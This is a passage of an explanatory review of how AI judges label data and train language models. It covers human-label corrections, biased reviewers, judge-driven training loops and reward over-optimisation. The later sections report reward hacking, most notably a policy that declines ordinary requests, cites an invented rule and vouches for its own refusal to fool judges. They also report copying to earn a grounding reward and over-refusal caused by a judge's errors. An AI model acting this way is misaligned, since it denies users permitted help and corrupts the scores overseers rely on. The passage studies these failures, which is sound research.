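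The gain can be larger when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. The theorem also rarely applies to close contests between two models, because the evaluated model's score is then its win rate. In the worked example, the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and the new model wins 55% of the time, so the limit of two doesn't apply. For two evenly matched models and a judge whose errors favour neither, the general formula gives a maximum gain of about 2.0 at 85% agreement and 2.8 at 90%.

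The theorem is about evaluation, where the goal is an unbiased estimate of an average score. It doesn't directly limit how much human labelling is needed for training, because a policy can learn from imperfect labels as long as they mostly push it in the right direction. Ding and colleagues also tried a training method, based on prediction-powered inference, that corrects the AI labels on comparisons people haven't labelled. Average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy for the worst-served people improved.

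### Dividing the budget

An AI judge can be useful in evaluation even if it seldom gives the same score as people. A judge that always scores answers two points too low never matches the human scores, but a few human labels are enough to correct it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also concludes that a judge can be useful without high agreement. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the worked example has a ρ² between these two thresholds.

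Developers can also split the human budget between gold labels and cheaper comparisons of two AI labels, as in the method by Dong and colleagues described earlier, which they call preference-calibrated active learning. Let ρ be the price of a gold label when a comparison costs 1 (here a price, not a correlation). In the simplest version, which picks items at random, comparisons are worth buying if

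ρ > (e_gold − e_AI) / (e_comparison − e_AI)

Each e measures how much information one kind of label provides for the final estimate. If the values are 1.0 for gold labels, 0.6 for comparisons and 0.4 for the AI labels alone, the ratio is 3. Comparisons are then worth buying if a gold label costs more than three times as much as a comparison.

Some gold labels are still needed because a comparison doesn't show how far the closer AI label is from the truth. If one model scores a message 14 for politeness and another scores it 18, learning that 14 is closer doesn't show whether the true score is 13 or 5. As the share of gold labels approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit.

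Dong and colleagues tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness, with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 providing the AI labels. The method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on gold labels, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. However, software computed the comparisons from the known human scores, so they were never wrong. Real raters would make mistakes, which would reduce the advantage.

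Other methods adjust how much they rely on the judge. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) feeds the judge's prediction into a statistical model that can learn to ignore it, and works out which comparisons people should label within a budget. *DIAL* (2026) combines human comparisons with verdicts from up to 21 AI judges. Relying on the judges' consensus worked well when there were many AI verdicts, but with fewer, using the human comparisons to revise the consensus helped more.

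### When checkers share the judge's bias

All of these corrections depend on human labels that are independent of the judge's. The previous section described raters who accepted many of an AI's mistakes after seeing its verdict. Suppose the people in the worked example saw the judge's labels and accepted half of the ones they would otherwise have rejected. The 40 disagreements would fall to 20, the correction would shrink to −2.5 points, and the estimated win rate would be 57.5%. The margin of error would also shrink, from 6.2 to about 4.5 points, so the audit would look more precise while being less accurate. Auditors should therefore label the cases without seeing the judge's verdict.

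Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study how to check a label when reviewers, human or AI, may share a bias. Their method can accept the label, ask a reviewer whether it is right, get a new label, or send the case to an arbitrator. The chance that a reviewer supports the current label is

P(support) = sigmoid(w + d) if the label is right
P(support) = sigmoid(−w + d) if the label is wrong

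Here w is the reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong, and d is the strength of the reviewers' shared bias towards the current label, which is zero for unbiased reviewers. If w is 1 and d is 2, biased reviewers support a wrong label 73% of the time, as often as unbiased reviewers support a right one, so more reviews of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases.

A system that treats the reviews as independent still goes from 70% to 99.7% confidence that the label is right after five supporting reviews. JABER also tracks the chance that the bias is present. If that chance starts at 30%, JABER's confidence in such a wrong label levels off at about 84% no matter how many reviews it collects, which can justify paying for a different kind of check.

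Yang and colleagues tested this on 40 factual claims, using AI models as the reviewers. The reviewers and the model that provided new labels saw the same background note, which included a provisional verdict and could be misleading. The arbitrator did not see the note. One claim concerned the publication date of *The Hobbit*, and the date in the note was a day too late. The reviewer and the relabelling model both followed the note and supported the wrong verdict. JABER estimated a 76% chance that this verdict was right but still sent the case to the arbitrator, which looked up the date and corrected the verdict.

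JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, while a version that ignored shared bias made one. A much simpler rule, which got a new label for every claim and called the arbitrator whenever that label differed from the original, also made no errors but cost 44% more. With so few claims, the test supports using an independent source but doesn't show that developers need JABER's more complex planning.

Rechecking a label without an independent source can reveal almost nothing about whether the label is right. On difficult comparison pairs from LLMBar, a test of AI judges, follow-up judgments supported the original label 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong.

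## Feeding the judgments back into training

Developers can use the labels on pairs and the scores on answers to train a reward model, train the policy directly with DPO, reward the policy as it writes new answers, or retrain the judge. A complete loop often combines several of these.

### One group of answers, four uses

The ibuprofen example ended with fitted strengths of 1.4 for answer C, 1.0 for B, −0.4 for D and −2.0 for A. To train a reward model, developers split the four answers into six labelled pairs. Suppose the current reward model scores B half a point above C. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives C a 38% chance of winning, and training on the pharmacist's label for C moves the scores towards ranking C above B. The finished reward model can score answers about other drugs without calling the judge again, but it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change.

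DPO applies the same kind of penalty to the policy itself. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the frozen copy of the starting model. With C as the preferred answer and A as the rejected one, the bracket starts at zero and the loss at 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of C and halves that of A, so the ratio of C's probability to A's rises fourfold. With β = 1, the formula gives C an 80% chance of beating A, and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the chance is only 53% and the loss is still 0.63, so training keeps raising the ratio. Reaching 80% would take about a millionfold increase. An increase that large is plausible because the probability of an answer is the product of the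 probabilities of hundreds of words, so small changes to each word multiply. A small β therefore lets the labels move the policy much further from the starting model than a large β does.

In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the policy writes the answers during training and each one receives a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

With the fitted strengths as rewards, this gives the scaled values from earlier, such as 1.05 for C and −1.50 for A. The update multiplies each advantage by ρ, the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and limits how far ρ can count:

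objective = min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the policy gains nothing further from making C more than 20% more likely than before, or A more than 20% less likely. A further penalty discourages drift from the starting model. GRPO learns from all four answers, whereas DPO learns only from the pairs that developers choose. However, GRPO needs a judge or reward model running throughout training.

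The fourth use is to retrain the judge. The judge compares B and C, and reinforcement learning can reward it for preferring C, as the pharmacist did.

### Training on lost battles

Microsoft researchers described an early complete loop in 2024. Luo, Sun and colleagues, in *Arena Learning*, had a 7-billion-parameter model, WizardLM-β, compete with three other chatbots. Llama 3 70B judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the model learned from its defeats:

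1. Wherever WizardLM-β lost, the winner's answer became an example for it to imitate.
2. The updated model competed again on new prompts, and the winning and losing answers became pairs for DPO.
3. A third set of battles supplied pairs for a reward model, which then trained the policy with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The next round restarted from the base model, with all the imitation examples collected so far. Each round used about 90,000 new prompts.

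| Model | WizardArena Elo | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 871 | 8.2% | 5.2 |
| Round 1 | 1214 | 25.1% | 19.8 |
| Round 2 | 1246 | 29.9% | 26.3 |
| Round 3 | 1274 | 34.2% | 31.5 |

WizardArena is the team's own test, and the Llama judge that labelled the training battles also scored it. The model gained 343 Elo points in round 1, 32 in round 2 and 28 in round 3. By the Elo formula, the round 1 model should beat the starting model 88% of the time, but the round 3 model should beat the round 2 model only 54% of the time. The other two tests, which normally use a GPT-4 model as the judge, also show the largest gain in round 1, but their gains shrink less sharply afterward.

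Imitation alone accounts for 246 of the 343 points in the first round. The starting model had seen only 10,000 conversations, so it had a lot to copy from larger chatbots. The judge helped mainly by finding the prompts where copying would be useful. Training on the 14,600 battles with a score gap of at least three points gave an Elo of 1117, compared with 1047 for training on all 30,000. More opponents also helped. In a separate test of the imitation stage, the model reached an Elo of 1057 with one opponent and 1159 with six.

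### Choosing opponents of the right strength

The choice of opponent matters even more when the policy learns only from wins and losses. In *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns 1 if the judge prefers it to an opponent's answer and 0 if not. A group in which every answer wins or every answer loses gives GRPO no training signal. With eight answers and independent results, that happens 43% of the time if the policy has a 90% chance of winning each comparison, but less than 1% of the time if it has a 50% chance.

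Elo-Evolve therefore favours opponents whose Elo rating is close to the policy's:

P(opponent k) ∝ exp(−|R_policy − R_k| / T)

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, starts at a rating of 1350, and its opponents are rated 1400, 1700 and 2000. With T = 200, the policy faces them on about 79%, 18% and 4% of prompts. If its rating reaches 1700, the middle opponent's share rises to 69%. Lowering T concentrates training on the opponent closest in rating. To limit padding, an answer gets no reward if it is more than 300 words longer than the opponent's.

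| Training, after 500 steps | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Separate scores from a reward model | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |
| Always against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Elo-Evolve | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

These results give only weak support for matching opponents. Elo-Evolve ties with the best fixed opponent on raw win rate, leads separate scoring by 0.6 points after the length correction, and ends slightly below the untrained model on MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench result to a decline in Qwen3-8B, the main opponent at that stage. But the opponents' answers came from a cache made before training, so no opponent could get worse. The falling scores they cite come from a policy trained only against Qwen3-8B. Training against a much weaker opponent, with 1.5 billion parameters, also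 worked surprisingly well, giving a length-corrected win rate of 37.5% after 300 steps, compared with 35.0% for Elo-Evolve at the same point.

### Eight rounds with people, then 26 million pairs without them

Neither of these loops collects new human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop built around a small number of them. The goal was to train a better reward model, starting from 40 million comparison pairs that came from more than 40 public sources and had labels of uneven quality. Adding 12 million of these pairs unfiltered produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the initial seed set.

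In the first stage, the team repeated a cycle eight times:

1. People label a set of gold pairs, following a detailed protocol.
2. Developers train a reward model on the pairs that language models have labelled, and test it on the gold pairs.
3. Software searches the pool of unchecked pairs for ones that resemble the reward model's mistakes.
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs. Their prompt includes up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples.
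5. The new labels join the training set, and the cycle starts again.

The number of similar pairs retrieved, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5
k = 8 · (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, the method finds eight similar pairs. It finds four for a pair at 60% and one for a pair at 95%. In the ibuprofen example, if the reward model preferred B to C, the method would look for eight similar pairs, perhaps ones in which only one answer adds a relevant warning. The pharmacist's label could then be one of the examples given to the language models when they judge those pairs. Routing methods such as *RLTHF* send people the pairs that look doubtful, whereas this method uses people's labels to find where the reward model fails and has language models do the additional labelling. One human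 label therefore influences many others, so any mistake in it spreads too.

The second stage used no human labour. The team trained a second, "gold" reward model only on human-checked pairs. One of the stage's filters kept a pair's existing label if the gold model and either the main reward model or the language models agreed with it. The stage brought the total to 26 million pairs. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept, so about one in seven may be wrong.

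The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model, based on Llama 3.1, averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. An experimental version that also used the 14 million discarded pairs, with their labels flipped, reached 88.6. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on four chat tests from 33.2 to 40.9. With the better of two older Skywork reward models, it rose to 34.4.

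### What the people contributed

Liu and colleagues also ran the first stage without human guidance, on an earlier, smaller version of the data. The table gives the reward model's average score after selected rounds. "Flipped" means training also used rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

| Round | Unfiltered labels | With people | With people, flipped | Without people | Without people, flipped |
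|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

By the eighth round, human guidance added 4.8 points without flipping and 8.5 with it. Flipping helped only when people had guided the filter, presumably because the unguided filter rejected many pairs whose labels were right.

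In the first round, the annotators' tools mattered as much as their judgment. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a model's notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. Raters in the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues also did better with search results. The protocol forbade annotators to let an assistant make the decision, but an annotator who consults one may still repeat its mistakes, and the gold labels would then contain errors that the labelling models share.

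Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per label. At that pace they would have made about 100,000 labels, or 0.4% of the final 26 million.

Newer language models may need less human help. A single judge combining all the models the team had used for labelling averaged 86.0 on the seven tests, about the same as the finished reward model. Those models included some with web search that joined only in the final stage. The team could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on the whole dataset, so the experiment does not show how much people would add to a loop that uses today's best judges.

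### Retraining the judge

A judge that writes out its reasoning can learn from the same labels, but each label carries little information. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses is right half the time, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever reasoning came before a correct guess.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reward the reasoning as well. They had 60,000 comparison pairs, of which 12,000 came with critiques written by people. A helper model learned from the critiques to list the key points that a good judgment of a given pair should mention. A second helper marks each point as covered, missing or misstated in the judge's critique, and the critique scores

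q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e count the covered, missing and misstated points. For answers B and C, the key points might be that both warn about the kidneys, that only C mentions diuretics, and that the extra warning is correct. A critique that covers two of these and omits the third scores 0.80. One that calls the extra warning false scores 0.67. The judge receives 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of q for a right one, so good reasoning never makes up for a wrong answer. If every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong, the judge tries once more with the key points in view, but without the correct label.

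The other 48,000 pairs have labels but no critiques. On these pairs, training rewards the first helper when critiques that reached the right verdict score higher on its key points. This extends the human critiques to subjects the critics never covered.

| Training of the judge | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Reward for the right verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2 | 70.3 |

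The scores are averages over seven tests of judging. The bonus for reasoning also improved the critiques, reducing the share of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts that rested on unreliable arguments from 25.8% to 17.1%. The EnGRICH judge also trained better policies. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the policy rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with the EnGRICH judge but fell to 83.7 with the judge trained only on verdicts. Some of the improvement may come from Qwen3.7-Max rather than from the people, because this much larger model turned the human critiques into key points and marked the first examples.

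Tasks with checkable answers can supply a judge with fresh labels without human labeling. Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, is trained this way. In its post about the model, the company explains that software can verify solutions in mathematics and competitive programming but usually can't verify research reports. For tasks like research reports, K2 compares its own answers using rubrics. Training keeps updating this critic as the policy changes, using K2's answers to checkable tasks, where the right verdict is known. Guo (2025) describes the result as subjective judgment grounded in objective tasks.

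The approach depends on whether skill at spotting a wrong proof carries over to spotting a shallow report. Llama 3.3 70B ranks very differently on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

Rubrics need updating as well. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a model revises the rubric for an AI agent after each round. The model reads reports of failed and successful runs, a list of failures that no criterion caught, and a list of criteria that applied to almost every run. It then proposes new criteria and more precise versions of the vague ones.

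### When the policy judges itself

K2 is a variant of a self-rewarding model, which acts as both policy and judge. In the original 2024 method, the model scores several of its own answers, uses the scores to form pairs of preferred and rejected answers, trains on the pairs with DPO, and repeats the process. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that fix bugs in software projects.

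Tests determine whether a fix works, but on hard problems every attempt may fail, which gives GRPO no learning signal. In the new method, the policy compares its failed attempts in pairs and judges which came closer to a working fix, for instance by finding the right file or making a sensible edit. A Bradley-Terry fit converts these judgments into a bonus between −0.15 and +0.15. A working fix earns 1, so failed attempts always score lower.

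| Model and training | Tests only | With self-judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

These figures are the shares of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the content of the verdicts matters. The larger model's gain is smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations of its baseline. On a second collection of issues, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after 400 steps than after 270, with or without the bonus.

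The policy is given the correct fix when it acts as the judge, but not while it works on the problem. The judge therefore has more information than the policy, although they are the same model, so the experiment is not a pure case of self-improvement either.

### Where the gains flatten

A judge with no outside information can teach the policy only what the judge can already recognise. As the policy approaches that level, its answers become harder to tell apart, and more labels fall on near-ties, where they are least reliable. To keep improving, the loop therefore needs new input in each round. Arena Learning used new prompts and other models' better answers to them, while the bug-fixing experiment used test results and known fixes.

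The Skywork experiment is the clearest evidence, because it compares a loop with and without one such source, in this case people. Without people, reward models trained on the filtered data gained 3.2 points over eight rounds, and those trained on the unfiltered data gained 2.2 just because the dataset grew. With people, the gain was 8.0 points. The first round added 3.0 of these, the next three together added 1.0, and the fifth and eighth added 1.8 each. Reward models trained on three comparable samples of the data differed by up to 0.6 points, so the small changes between rounds mean little. The larger jumps suggest that a loop can still improve after a plateau of two or three rounds.

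Additional rounds also take more training than they first appear to. Arena Learning retrained its model from the base each time, and after the imitation stage of round 2 the model scored 1163, below the 1214 reached at the end of round 1. DPO and PPO had to make up that difference before the round could show any gain.

### Correcting the training data instead

All these loops depend on the comparisons being good enough to train on. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested what happens when they aren't. A small model wrote example answers for a larger one to imitate, and another small model compared the larger model's answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following.

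Imitation worked fairly well, and the larger model became more accurate than the small one that had written its examples. DPO then added little or nothing because of a tradeoff in β, which controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. With perfect comparisons, a small β worked best because the policy could move far from its faulty starting point. When the comparisons were unreliable, a small β made the policy worse as it learned the judge's mistakes. A large β prevented that but kept the policy too close to the errors it had picked up by imitation.

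Iterative label refinement uses the same comparisons to repair the examples:

1. Developers split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Each model writes new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen, so it cannot repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. The unreliable judge compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. Where the judge prefers the new answer, it replaces the old one, up to 15% of the examples per round.
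5. Developers train a new model from the base on the revised examples.

Suppose that 100 proposed replacements would fix 50 errors and introduce 50. A judge that is right 60% of the time accepts 30 of the good replacements and 20 of the bad ones, so the data gain a net ten correct answers. Accepting all 100 would gain none. When Ye and colleagues replaced examples without comparing them first, performance fell. With the comparisons, refinement beat DPO in all four pairings of models and tasks.

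They repeated the experiment with people under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. One participant explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that isn't on maps. Another participant chose the model's correct explanation over that one. Refinement again improved the policy more than DPO did.

The result applies most directly where the original examples contain many errors, because refinement repairs those errors. A developer whose policy starts from good examples has less to gain. The comparison covers only DPO, not reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. The human experiment had only two rounds, and participants accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second.

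## What happens when a model is trained to please its judge

A judge that is accurate when training begins can become inaccurate later, because training changes the answers it has to judge. The policy moves towards answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A fixed test set measures the judge's error rate only on the answers it contains.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the judge's highest score. On a test set of ordinary answers, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice. But if developers sample 1,000 answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that the sample contains at least one such answer is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Reinforcement learning samples fewer answers per prompt, but each time one of these appears, training makes similar answers more likely in later samples.

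### The over-optimisation curve

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the judge's score lowers true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a policy reaches that stage. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the same answers with the large one, whose score counted as true quality. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

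They optimised either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. To measure how far this moved the policy, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy writes exactly as it did at the start and grows as its probabilities change. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, true quality R followed these curves:

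best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)
reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Quality returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them further before quality fell. More training labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

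Random errors in the judge's scores can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average, so training still raises quality, but by half as much as the score. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers the judge learned from. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

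Overoptimization also happens in training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with quality measured by win rates as judged by GPT-4. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

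### When the gold judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* repeated this design in March 2026 with judges that can reason. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, some answering at once and others reasoning first. Each of these judges then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

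Most policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. The gold judge's scores for these policies depended on the kind of judge used in training, and a training judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict those scores. In this table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
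|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge still showed the usual reward hacking, even though that judge had a rubric from the gold judge for every prompt. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

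The good results in the last two rows are misleading because the Llama policy had learned to decline ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add text vouching for its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found this behavior in all of them. The gold judge accepted these refusals as correct and gave them high scores. Its prompt already warned against such tricks, and rewriting the prompt several more times to target this one did not help.

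The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the time on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That put it ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, but it scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, used similar methods and reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. The two Qwen policies did worse on Arena-Hard, so the outcome depends on the policy as well as the judge.

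The gold judge's scores seem to have risen because the training judge had learned to copy its reasoning. When Qwen3-8B judges learned to reason from scores alone, or from short reasoning traces, the policies trained against them mostly got low scores from the gold judge. A judge trained on the gold judge's full reasoning probably picks up its blind spots too, so the same answers fool both. In that case, the rising scores measure how similar the two judges are. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and a stronger judge might not be fooled by these answers, but the policy that fooled them was a much weaker model than either.

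### Good scores for worse answers

In most reward hacking, the policy finds answers that meet the judge's criterion but are of little use, which requires no deception. This is easiest when the judge grades without a reference answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) found that, on quantitative questions about solar-cell materials, Qwen3-14B without a reference reported more than twice the true accuracy and accepted 45.7% of wrong answers, which training against it would reward.

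A model trained on a reasonable but incomplete criterion can score well while its answers get worse. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages, with a reward for sentences that the passages support. The reward reached 98.9 out of 100, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of copied text nearly doubled, and the score for containing the correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Copying earned the reward because a copied sentence is almost always supported, whether or not it answers the question.

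Each attempt to stop the copying led to another shortcut. A penalty on KL divergence held copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier. A penalty on copying worked as intended, but the policy then declined 64.5% of the questions, and 67.4% of its sentences were vacuous.

Rewards that add up points for several desirable features have a similar weakness. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent earned separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. Its training score was about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers first suspected the limit on answer length, but doubling it changed nothing because the agent could still earn those points without being right.

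Training can also degrade anything the judge doesn't see. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, higher than a judge with 235 billion parameters, but it saw only the final answers. When the developers added a reward for the shortest reasoning, the policy's average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores for its answers rose. The developers recommend penalising length only when it falls outside a permitted range.

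A few wrong verdicts can have a large effect if they concern one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained a model to answer factual questions or say that it didn't know. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only those twelve verdicts by hand, which raised refusals from 5% to 90%. The model still knew the capitals, since it named 94% of them correctly when it could not decline. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem.

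In the same experiments, wrong answers that the judge had accepted did much less damage. The model memorised each one for its own question and did not extend the error to other questions.

### A run in which the judge's own score fell

The judge's score does not always keep rising during training. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 321 prompts, each with several instructions and about seven expert-written criteria. Gemini 3 Flash checked responses against the criteria, and the weighted result was the reward. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and 0.698 in the next two. On 81 validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45.

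This failure differs from over-optimisation, in which the training judge's scores stay high. When those scores fall, unstable training is the more likely cause. The policy's answers also became less varied in the later passes, which fits that explanation. The developers would not have noticed the problem from the KL divergence, which stayed small, or from the format of the answers.

The improvement up to step 25 is also less certain than it looks. Step 25 was the best of ten checkpoints, and Rao and Callison-Burch chose it using the same 81 prompts they used to report the gain. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, which could be chance. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 with Gemini as the judge, but only from 25 to 26 with GPT-5.4-mini. Some of the difference may come from the new answers rather than the new judge.

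### Preference leakage and repeated rounds

The choice of evaluation judge matters even when the policy never trains against a judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a judge can overrate a model that learned from the judge's own answers or from those of a related model. Two models are related if one descends from the other through training or if they belong to the same model family.

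To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a small model to imitate each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other. Take the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers. If GPT-4o gives it a win rate of w_own and Gemini gives it w_other, its leakage is

leakage = (w_own − w_mean) / w_mean, where w_mean = (w_own + w_other) / 2

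The score for a pair of judges is the average over their two copies. If each judge gives its own copy 64% of the wins and the other judge gives that copy 36%, the score is 28%. These are the averages over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2:

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B copies | Qwen2.5-14B copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
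| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences rather than that they are unbiased. If so, using one to check a policy trained on the other would reveal little. Leakage grew with the share of training data from the related model and was strongest in the smallest models, perhaps because they learn mostly surface features such as format.

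A flywheel creates such relationships automatically, because the policy imitates answers that the judge picked and the next judge trains on the previous judge's labels. Even a constant bias then compounds from round to round. In an invented example, half of a policy's answers are heavily formatted, and when two answers are otherwise equal, the judge picks the formatted one 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. If each round of training multiplies the odds of a formatted answer by 1.5, the formatted share rises to 60% after one round, 77% after three and 88% after five. The judge's bias may also grow if the next judge learns from pairs in which the formatted answer usually wins. The main experiment by Li and colleagues covers a single round of imitation, so it doesn't show how fast this happens in practice.

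### Stopping early

A common precaution is a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In tests by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect on true quality as stopping training sooner. At a given distance from the starting point, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. In the gpt-oss-120b experiments, a KL penalty also failed to prevent reward hacking by policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

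Stopping early works only if developers can tell when the model's performance peaks. In the *Autorubric* run, checking every five steps was enough to save a usable checkpoint. The search agent's decline was visible because its questions had known answers. With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps, just as the model adopted the deceptive strategy, so a developer watching those scores would have had reason to continue.

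### A second judge

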